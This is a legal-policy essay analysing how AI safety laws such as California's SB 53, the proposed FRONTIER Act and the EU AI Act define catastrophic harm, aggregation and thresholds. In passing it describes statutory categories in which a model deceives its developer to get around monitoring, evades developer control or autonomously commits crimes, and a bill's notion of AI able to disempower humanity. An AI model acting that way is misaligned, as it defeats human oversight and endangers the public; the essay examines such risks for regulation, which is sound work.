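# Legal thresholds for catastrophic AI harm, and for harm to part of a population

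## How a law defines large-scale harm

A harm threshold is the amount or kind of harm, or risk of harm, that triggers a legal duty or power. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence need such thresholds to cover disasters without regulating every minor chatbot mishap. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places duties on developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and Illinois have approved similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, found that the current US state bills measure harm in deaths and dollars, while the EU rules also cover disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

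Drafters of a law on catastrophic AI harm must decide how much harm meets the threshold. They may also want one rule for harm to everyone and another for harm to many. For example, a legislature might reasonably want to address both a model that could disable every hospital in a country and one that could disable a third of them. Covering both cases in one statute is difficult. Congress tried to do this for wildlife in the Endangered Species Act, which protects species in danger "throughout all or a significant portion of" their range, and agencies and judges have argued over those words for more than twenty years.

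### The parts of a harm threshold

People tend to remember a harm threshold as a number, but the number is one of seven things a drafter has to decide.

A law can define large-scale harm by its kind (such as deaths, injuries, lost property or a failed power grid), its amount, and the population or system against which officials measure that amount. The last of these is easy to leave out. SB 53 sets its threshold in absolute terms, at a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty-one deaths are enough whether they occur in a village of 60 or in a state of tens of millions. If the threshold were instead deaths among one percent of residents, a single death would meet it in the village, while the state would need hundreds of thousands.

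The fourth element is the causal link between the AI model and the harm. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires that the developer's work on the model "materially contribute" to the harm. It also excludes risks from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. For example, if a model repeats a recipe for poison that is available in a library, the risk from that recipe does not count.

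SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for the probability of harm. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" but doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", though it defines twelve other terms, including "property" and "deploy". A developer who estimates the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack at one in ten thousand has to guess whether that risk is material.

The aggregation rule determines whether officials add together harms from several events, places or dates. California's legislators counted only harm "arising from a single incident". If a model carries out ten separate cyberattacks, unsupervised, and each kills ten people, a hundred people die but no single incident passes the threshold of fifty. Much therefore depends on what counts as one incident. If the model exploits the same software flaw at ten hospitals over a month, a lawyer could argue that this is one incident or that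 it is ten.

The last part of the definition is the legal consequence, which can be light or heavy. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. The heavier the consequence, the more precise the rest of the definition has to be. A vague threshold is tolerable if crossing it only means writing a document, but much less so if it means switching off a product that millions of people use.

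### Harm that has happened and risk of harm

A threshold can apply to harm that has already occurred or to harm that might occur. When the harm has occurred, the parties establish how many people died and what caused the deaths. A threshold for risk can apply before anyone is hurt, so the parties argue about forecasts, and much depends on how likely the harm must be to meet the threshold.

California's SB 53 defines both a forward-looking "catastrophic risk" and a "critical safety incident". The act's publishing duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

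SB 53's planning duties begin with risks on the scale of fifty deaths, but its reporting duties can begin with a single injury. In AGORA's copy of the act, one injury is enough if it results from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its outputs). No injury is needed if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only one type of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, depends on the larger threshold.

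### Why two clauses tend to collapse into one

Suppose a statute has two clauses, either of which triggers a shutdown order. The whole-system clause applies when a model endangers an entire population, market or society, and the partial-harm clause applies when it endangers a significant portion of one. This wording leaves open what counts as "significant".

One answer is that a portion is significant only if its loss would endanger the whole. Take an electricity grid with five regions. On this reading the northern region is a significant portion only if its collapse would put the whole grid in danger. But then any model that endangers the northern region also endangers the whole grid, and the whole-system clause already covers it. The partial-harm clause adds nothing. (This assumes that the whole-system clause covers danger to the whole. If it covered only a completed, total collapse, the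 partial-harm clause would still catch cases short of that.)

Another answer is that any large portion counts in its own right, say a fifth of the grid's customers. This gives the partial-harm clause a purpose but makes the whole-system clause redundant. A model that endangers all the customers also endangers a fifth of them, so a legislature could delete the whole-system clause without changing any outcome.

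The statute covers any case that satisfies the whole-system clause or the partial-harm clause. If harm to a portion counts only through its effect on the whole system, every case that satisfies the partial-harm clause also satisfies the whole-system clause, so the partial-harm clause is redundant. If harm to any large portion counts, the whole-system clause is redundant, because any case that satisfies it also satisfies the partial-harm clause. For both clauses to matter, some case must satisfy only the whole-system clause and another must satisfy only the partial-harm clause.

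That result holds only if the other elements stay the same, and the most obvious one to vary is the consequence. If harm to a portion leads to a report and harm to the whole leads to a shutdown, W can sit inside P without being redundant, because the cases in W are treated differently. Drafters already vary consequences by the kind of harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as CSIS summarises it, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

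A model can satisfy the whole-system clause but not the partial-harm clause if the partial-harm clause requires a higher probability. The chance of ruining everyone can never exceed the chance of ruining at least a fifth of the population, so if both clauses require the same probability, any model that satisfies the whole-system clause also satisfies the partial-harm clause. But if the whole-system clause required a 1 percent chance and the partial-harm clause a 10 percent chance, a model with a 2 percent chance of ruining everyone and a 3 percent chance of ruining at least a fifth would satisfy only the whole-system clause.

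The available evidence does not show any enacted AI law that pairs the two clauses. SB 53's definitions contain no such pair, and its thresholds are absolute counts or specific events, not shares of a population. CSIS reports no pairing either in its comparison, which includes the New York and Illinois laws and the EU's rules. This is decent evidence but not proof, because CSIS summarised the laws for other purposes and its analysis stops at June 2026. It could have missed a pairing in the details of those laws or in a newer statute. For now, any prediction of how courts would treat such a pair has to rest on how they read statutes generally.

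### How courts choose between readings

Judges usually begin with ordinary meaning, which they look for in dictionaries and everyday usage, but they disagree about how to proceed from there. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) describes two main camps in the United States. Purposivists favour the reading that advances a statute's purpose, while textualists keep mainly to its words. Ordinary meaning won't settle much about "significant portion" for either camp, because "significant" can mean large or important, and a small portion can be important.

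Courts also use canons of construction, which are presumptions about how legislatures write. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes several that are relevant here. Courts presume that different terms in one statute have different meanings, which favours reading "all" and "a significant portion" differently. They also presume that a word's meaning depends partly on the words around it, so a lawyer could argue that harm to a portion named right beside "all" must be nearly as grave as harm to all. When canons conflict, courts use context to decide which one prevails.

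The most relevant canon here is the rule against surplusage, under which courts should avoid readings that leave words in a statute with no effect. The Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) is a useful example because the overlap was numerical. Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a mandatory minimum of 15 years. A federal "safety valve" lets judges go below the minimum if, among other things, the defendant "does not have" (A) more than four criminal-history points, (B) a prior three-point offense, and (C) a prior two-point violent offense. Pulsifer had two three-point offenses but no two-point violent one. He argued that only having all three disqualified a defendant, while the government argued that having any one did.

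The Court decided the case mainly on arithmetic, not grammar. Both sides relied on the same dictionary definition of "and". On Pulsifer's reading, anyone who met B (a three-point offense) and C (a two-point offense) would have at least five points, and so would always meet A (more than four points). A would then have "no work to do", because removing it would not change who qualified. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the canon against surplusage applies "with special force" when a reading makes a whole subparagraph redundant.

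Her test is whether deleting a clause would change the outcome of any case, and it applies directly to the paired clauses. It counts against both simple readings of "significant", because each makes one clause redundant. On one reading, the portion matters only through its effect on the whole, and on the other, any large portion is enough. A court can use the canon to reject either reading, but not to decide whether the right figure is 20 percent or 60 percent, so the canon is less helpful than either side in a dispute would like.

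Kagan gave a second reason in *Pulsifer* for rejecting the defendant's reading. It would have denied leniency to a defendant with one three-point offense and one two-point violent offense, but allowed it to a defendant with several three-point violent offenses and no two-point violent offense. Reading "a significant portion" as "some but not all" would separate that clause from the whole-system clause, but this works only if the whole-system clause carries a consequence at least as severe. Otherwise, the law would treat harm to the whole system more leniently than harm to part of it.

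The surplusage canon is a presumption that text and context can rebut. The Congressional Research Service brief notes that the Supreme Court has acknowledged that "redundancies are common in statutory drafting", and that the best reading of a statute may contain some. Legislators sometimes name the greater harm alongside the lesser one for emphasis or out of caution. A court could decide that they did so in "all or a significant portion" and treat one half of the phrase as redundant.

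### Who decides what "significant" means

For forty years, the agency that ran a federal program often decided what an unclear term in its statute meant. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judges would not have chosen. *Chevron* was itself a dispute about part and whole, because the Clean Air Act required permits for a "stationary source" of pollution without making clear whether that meant each piece of equipment in a plant or the entire plant. The Environmental Protection Agency had chosen the entire plant, and the Court deferred to it.

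The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that system. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", which judges must find for themselves, and that an ambiguity in a statute does not give an agency the power to resolve it. A court may still give weight to an agency's view according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, a standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Courts will therefore give less weight to the view of an agency that keeps changing its reading of "significant" than to that of one that chose a reading early and kept it. Earlier decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* remain binding precedent.

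Kagan dissented, and several of her examples look a lot like harm thresholds. In one, Congress had ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park. She asked how much of the park has to be quiet, and for how many hours a day. She thought that no dictionary could answer this and that an expert agency, answerable to an elected president, should. Roberts replied that courts routinely handle technical statutes with the agency's expertise before them. Kagan seems right that nobody can derive a percentage from the word "substantial". But under the majority's ruling, Congress can still expressly give that choice to an agency.

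Roberts cited a nuclear safety statute that requires notice of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term by regulation. Where Congress delegates like this, judges respect the agency's definition and check that it is reasoned and within the authority Congress delegated. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also give an agency discretion to make policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists more specific statutes and more express delegations among the ways Congress might respond. If a clause refers to a "significant portion" of a population, Congress should therefore either define the term or name the agency that will. If it does neither, a judge will probably set the first binding definition during a lawsuit.

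*Loper Bright* rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it governs how federal courts review federal agencies. The frontier AI laws passed in the United States so far are state laws, and state courts have their own rules for reviewing state agencies. In any case, California's legislators kept control of the harm threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

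## The case for fixed counts of deaths and dollars

Putting a number in the statute is the simplest way to keep a court from having to decide what "catastrophic" means. California, New York and Illinois all use the same numbers, 50 people and $1 billion, and the main federal bill copies them. There is a good case for using numbers, but a much weaker one for these in particular, mostly because nobody seems to have written down a reason for choosing them.

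### California's definition, phrase by phrase

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a few exclusions, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model the company keeps private therefore still counts if thieves could copy it, or if employees use it for research and lose control of it.

Large developers must decide for themselves what counts as a "foreseeable and material" risk. Under the act, which AGORA reproduces, each must publicly describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds used to determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In practice, this means turning "more than 50 people" into something engineers can test, such as whether a model can guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. The count sets how severe the outcome must be, but not how likely.

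The developer's work must also "materially contribute" to the harm, a looser link than causing it. If terrorists spend six months on a chemical weapon and a model solves the one step they couldn't, the model has probably contributed materially, even though people did nearly all the work. The act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". This exclusion fails the deletion test from *Pulsifer* because such harm already falls outside the definition, but the redundancy is harmless.

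The count of people combines deaths with serious injuries, so an attack that kills five and seriously injures 46 is enough. (The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the federal bill, has "50+" instead of "more than 50", which is slightly wrong.) Property damage is counted separately, so a cyberattack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, though most of us would think it worse than one that seriously injures 51 people and damages no property.

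Property can be "tangible or intangible", which presumably includes things like stolen cryptocurrency, but it does not include the value of shares. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, describes this exclusion as a late clarification. The exclusion matters because a well-publicised attack on one large company can reduce its market value by more than $1 billion in an afternoon.

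The next phrase is ambiguous. The harm must arise "from a single incident", but those words come straight after "property", so a lawyer could argue that they limit only the property count. On that reading, deaths from many separate incidents would count together, and they wouldn't have to involve the kinds of conduct that the act goes on to list, because the list is attached to the word "incident". Legislators can hardly have meant this. The committee's analysis applies the limit to both people and property. The federal bill has a comma before the phrase, which makes that reading more natural. The California act has no comma there, but California judges would probably still apply the limit to both.

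Finally, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The oversight condition leaves a large gap, because a criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital network is arguably supervising it, which would take the attack outside the definition. The federal bill narrows the gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so a model's help in developing one can count even if a human is supervising the model.

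The exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government, as well as information that is already public. If the military uses a frontier model lawfully in an operation that kills hundreds of people, the risk of those deaths is not a catastrophic risk under California law.

### Where the numbers came from

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes SB 1047 as it stood in June 2024, three months before the veto. At that point, the bill's definition of "critical harm" did not specify a number of deaths. It covered "mass casualties" from weapons of mass destruction, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits autonomously. Cyberattack damage could come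 from one incident or from "multiple related incidents". The definition also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity".

By July 2025, Wiener's SB 53 covered more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the threshold for deaths or serious injuries had fallen from 100 to 50, and the bill no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct" or a clause about models that merely assist in a cyberattack.

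Almost every change that summer narrowed the bill. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen of them, including lower fines and the end of a plan for independent audits. Halving the count of people widened the bill, but the analysis does not mention it as a change. Perhaps Wiener accepted the narrower "single incident" in return for the lower count, but the two analyses neither support that guess nor rule it out.

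The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), comes closest to giving a reason for the number. After describing the 100-person version, it states that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". This supports a high number, but it applies equally well to 30 or 3,000. The sentence was gone by September, when the number had been halved to 50.

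Both analyses also quote a recommendation from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This explains why public information doesn't count under the definition and why the listed conduct used to require an expert, but it has no bearing on the number of deaths required.

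Other legislators then took up California's figure. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold for critical harm of 100 people or $1 billion, but an amendment in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which uses a count of 50. Illinois adopted the same standard in SB 315 in July 2026. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that its threshold was also more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which repeats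 California's definition almost word for word.

Several legislatures now support the count, but there is still no published reason for it. None of SB 53's sixteen findings about AI explains the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The two committee analyses don't explain them either, and Trahan's summary only restates them.

Legislators do not seem to have derived either figure from the other. A threshold of 100 people or $1 billion treats one person as equivalent to $10 million of property, and a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion raises that to $20 million. If legislators had started from a view about what a life is worth relative to property, they should have halved the dollar figure when they halved the number of people, but they kept it at $1 billion.

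### Similar counts, different consequences

Rival bills often set critical harm at the same numbers, 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion, but the purpose of some is nearly the opposite of California's. In the table, Anthropic is the AI company that makes the Claude models, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

| Law or proposal | What meeting the threshold leads to |
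|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted 2025; more than 50 people or $1 billion) | Published plans, risk summaries and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill; same counts) | Disclosure and audits, plus emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A court order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (10 deaths or $100 million) | Shutdown |
| Illinois SB 3444 | A shield from liability |
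| Future of Life Institute model bill (with its own aggregation rule) | Strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault |

California's version is the mildest. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own plan. A company that honestly discloses a serious risk and follows its plan for managing it has complied.

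The FRONTIER Act would attach far greater consequences to the same wording. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. Before it is issued, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, though the Secretary can skip this if time is too short. After the order, the developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within thirty days of the request. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. According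 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, violations would cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The word "imminent" should raise the threshold for suspending a model, but it's not clear that it does. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model with a material chance of helping someone kill 51 people three years from now poses a present risk, even though the deaths are distant. Under a literal reading, the power to suspend a model would therefore begin at the same point as the duty to write about it. A court would have good reason to resist this reading, since it would make "imminent" redundant, and could require that the harm itself be near. The drafters could settle the matter by defining the term as a catastrophic risk whose harm is likely to occur soon.

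The bill also uses the definition to limit liability. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside reviewers, called independent verification organizations, and would give those reviewers immunity from lawsuits over losses from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity can protect a careless reviewer more when more people are hurt. Suppose a reviewer carelessly approves a model that then causes a disaster of a listed kind. If 60 people die, their families have almost no claim against the reviewer, but if 45 die, the immunity arguably doesn't apply because the harm is below the threshold.

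This reversal affects any liability shield that uses a fixed count. Companies want a high threshold when meeting it brings duties, but a low one when meeting it brings protection. A legislator therefore learns very little about which of two bills is stricter from the fact that both use 100 people or $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act is not law. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported its introduction on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.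 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

### What supporters get from a fixed count

Supporters of fixed counts mainly argue that companies can know their legal position, that the same rule can apply everywhere, and that the law does not interfere with ordinary business.

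The claim about notice is partly right. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "clear rules of the road", and a threshold of 50 people is clearer than "mass casualties". Anyone with a list of the dead and injured can apply the count after a disaster, but it doesn't help anyone judge beforehand how likely such a disaster is. Computing power and revenue, not the count, determine whether the law covers a company, and the company can check both before it starts training.

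Fixed counts did not make all of SB 53 clear. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a "brightline threshold" in the bill's whistleblower rules, according to the committee's September analysis. Those rules protect certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The groups called these terms "inherently subjective" and pointed out that researchers often disagree about what is risky. Their objection was reasonable, because an employee deciding whether to report still had to make a judgement call even though the definition of catastrophic risk already contained two exact numbers.

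The better argument for fixed counts is uniformity. A company that sells one model across the country would prefer to assess it once, and it largely can if California, New York and Illinois use the same counts. SB 53 encourages uniformity by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office describes as preventing "a patchwork of state regulations", would go further. It would bar states from imposing their own new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including audits and reports on catastrophic risk.

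Still, laws with the same counts of deaths and dollars can cover different risks. California's law covers "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the federal bill covers any help "that is not publicly available". A model that gives a beginner a simple but unpublished tip about releasing a toxin might meet only the federal standard. A developer that relied on the matching numbers could miss this difference.

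Supporters also say that a high count keeps the law narrow. Bad tax advice from a chatbot doesn't oblige the company behind it to file a catastrophic-risk plan, and a small state office can concentrate on the worst cases. A narrow law is also easier to pass. Anthropic, which would have to comply with SB 53, supported it, and Newsom signed it a year after vetoing its predecessor.

SB 53 seems to have changed minds because it mainly required companies to publish information, while SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a model. The numbers in the definition of critical harm do not explain the new bill's success. In his veto message, Newsom did not object to that definition. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models while ignoring whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. In its letter of support for SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather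 than "prescriptive technical mandates".

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics can fairly ask why a fifty-first victim should make a legal difference. Legislators have given no reason for choosing 50 over 49, or even over 20 or 200, and the number halved in two months without any public explanation.

Defenders of fixed counts usually reply that any exact threshold looks arbitrary. Nobody can show that a driver becomes dangerous at exactly 66 miles per hour, but a speed limit is still better than telling people to drive sensibly. I think this reply succeeds for a disclosure law. A company that studies how its model could help a bioterrorist will produce estimates that range over hundreds or thousands of deaths, so moving the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 would rarely change what it has to publish.

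The reply is weaker when crossing the threshold has severe consequences. If it triggered strict liability, one more injured person could determine whether all the others have to prove fault, and lawyers would argue over whether a broken wrist is a "serious injury", a term that SB 53 doesn't define. A court order to shut down a widely used model would lead to similar disputes. A legislature that wants these consequences should be able to explain how it chose its number.

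The numbers are also hard to update because no reasons are given for them. California's yearly review leaves them out. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to allow for inflation, but the $1 billion would stay fixed until Congress changed it. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $1 billion in twenty years would be worth about $550 million in today's money, so the law would cover steadily smaller disasters without anyone having decided that it should. Adding one line to link the figure to a price index would fix this.

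### Harm that accumulates

The objection to "single incident" is more serious. Suppose a model runs a fraud without human supervision and steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretense is on California's list. Under the July 2025 wording, this would have been an easy case because the thefts form one scheme. Under the enacted wording, the developer can argue that there were 200,000 incidents of $10,000 each. A prosecutor could answer that the whole fraud is one incident, and might win, but legislators removed the word "scheme" from the bill, and courts tend to give weight to such deletions.

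One defence of the narrower wording is that almost any popular product would fail a test that added up harm over time. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading chatbots. Over a year, some of them will follow bad medical advice or crash a car while reading a reply, and the total could easily pass 50 serious injuries. The test would then classify the harm as catastrophic simply because so many people use the product.

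I don't find this convincing, because the list of conduct would exclude injuries from bad medical advice even if California counted them over a century. Bad advice isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or a theft, and a model that gives it hasn't normally escaped anyone's control. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would mainly bring in linked crimes like the fraud above, which I would expect a law on catastrophic risk to cover.

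A better argument for limiting aggregation is that a model's contribution to each event is harder to show when the harm is added up over a longer period and more separate events. A developer can investigate an attack on a power station, but it would struggle to reconstruct ten thousand small thefts, some of which a human gang may have committed with the same software. But limiting aggregation to related incidents, as SB 1047 did in its clause on cyberattacks, would have been enough.

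Supporters can also point out that SB 53 isn't the only law that applies. Fraud is a crime however much is lost, and victims can sue. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on how people use AI. SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person, so the state would learn of some small incidents before they added up to a large one. But a fraud in which the model does what its operator set it up to do involves no loss of control, so the state might hear nothing from the developer until the losses were enormous.

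Even a generous aggregation rule would miss some accumulated harm. The two committee analyses of SB 53 discuss at length dangers such as mass persuasion, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies, and warn of profound implications for democracy and human rights. The definition includes none of these. A model that gradually convinced half a country to distrust its elections might never kill or injure anyone, and no one could put a dollar figure on the damage.

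## The case for qualitative standards about society as a whole

A model that slowly convinced half a country to distrust its elections could fall under the EU's AI Act, even if it injured no one. The Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it defines by the character of the harm rather than by a number of deaths or an amount in euros. According to CSIS, no current US state law covers as many models or as many kinds of risk and harm.

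The argument for qualitative standards is that some of the worst harms, such as the loss of trust in the courts or of a people's ability to govern itself, can't be counted the way deaths can. A fixed numerical threshold also treats very different disasters alike. Under California's definition, a risk of 51 deaths and a risk to everyone alive trigger the same duties.

### The EU's definition, clause by clause

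Article 3(65) of the Act first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. If an old, weak model writes phishing emails as well as a new one, the risk from phishing emails is arguably not specific to advanced models. Developers would struggle to apply this test on its own, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold.

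The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", wording that reflects the Act's main legal basis, the EU's treaty power to regulate its internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". On a literal reading, harm to society counts only if it also has a significant impact on the market. In the election example, the developer's lawyer could concede that the model had damaged democracy but argue that trade carried on as before. A court would probably reject this argument, because recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harm to democratic processes as an example of systemic risk.

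"Society as a whole" probably means harm that people suffer collectively, whatever share of the population they make up, rather than harm to all of society. The phrase comes last in a list joined by "or", and anything that ruined an entire society would already have damaged public health or safety. The phrase therefore adds something only if it covers harm that the rest of the list misses, most plausibly damage to shared institutions that violates no particular person's rights. The same recital gives the example of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and a city is a small part of a union of about 450 million people. If an American drafter copied the phrase into a statute with a separate clause for partial harm, this meaning might be lost, because a judge would then have a reason to contrast the whole with the part.

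Finally, the EU definition requires that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build products on a model and the people who use those products. An automated fraud made up of 200,000 small thefts is an awkward case under California's single-incident rule, but it easily meets this requirement.

### How the EU made the definition usable

Article 3(65) alone does not give companies enough detail to plan their compliance. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

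The Code names four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's list has close equivalents of the first three but not of harmful manipulation. That risk includes distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, so a developer has to consider the election example in advance.

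Signatories must also look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. The Code describes features that make a risk more likely to qualify: it spreads faster than people can respond, it sets off further harms, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can cause it. Suppose thousands of banks use the same model to manage their reserves, and it gives them all the same bad advice. California's definition wouldn't apply, because nobody used a weapon or launched a cyberattack, and the model didn't escape anyone's control. But the harm would cascade quickly from bank to bank, so a European developer would have good reason to assess the risk.

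For each of the four named risks, the company must then set measurable tiers based mainly on what its model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable. The approach therefore still uses thresholds, but they measure capabilities and the company sets them. Companies can update the tiers much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They can also set the tiers leniently, and it is then up to the Commission's AI Office to object.

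Reporting uses a more concrete definition. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to qualify, and most people could apply this list without a lawyer. But if a cyberattack closed a city's hospitals for a week and they all reopened, a company could claim that the disruption was reversible, even though it was serious. A breach of fundamental rights doesn't have to be serious, so a single discriminatory decision could qualify. The Code allows two days to report infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or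 the environment.

The EU therefore uses its broad definition for planning and a list of specific events for reporting, much as California does. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act includes no prison sentences.

### American proposals about humanity

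Some members of Congress want to ban AI systems because of what they could do to humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second is a system that can "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the EU's figure, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules.

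The part about disempowerment measures capability, so a system could break the law without harming anyone. That makes sense for this kind of threat, because if a machine could disempower humanity, a law that applied only after the first reported incident would be useless.

It is less clear who "humanity" is. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar write that disempowerment includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only overthrowing it. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so both descriptions treat harm to a part of humanity as harm to all of it. The word "undermining" lowers the threshold much further. A model that could run a good disinformation campaign might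 undermine a government, but few people would call that the disempowerment of humanity.

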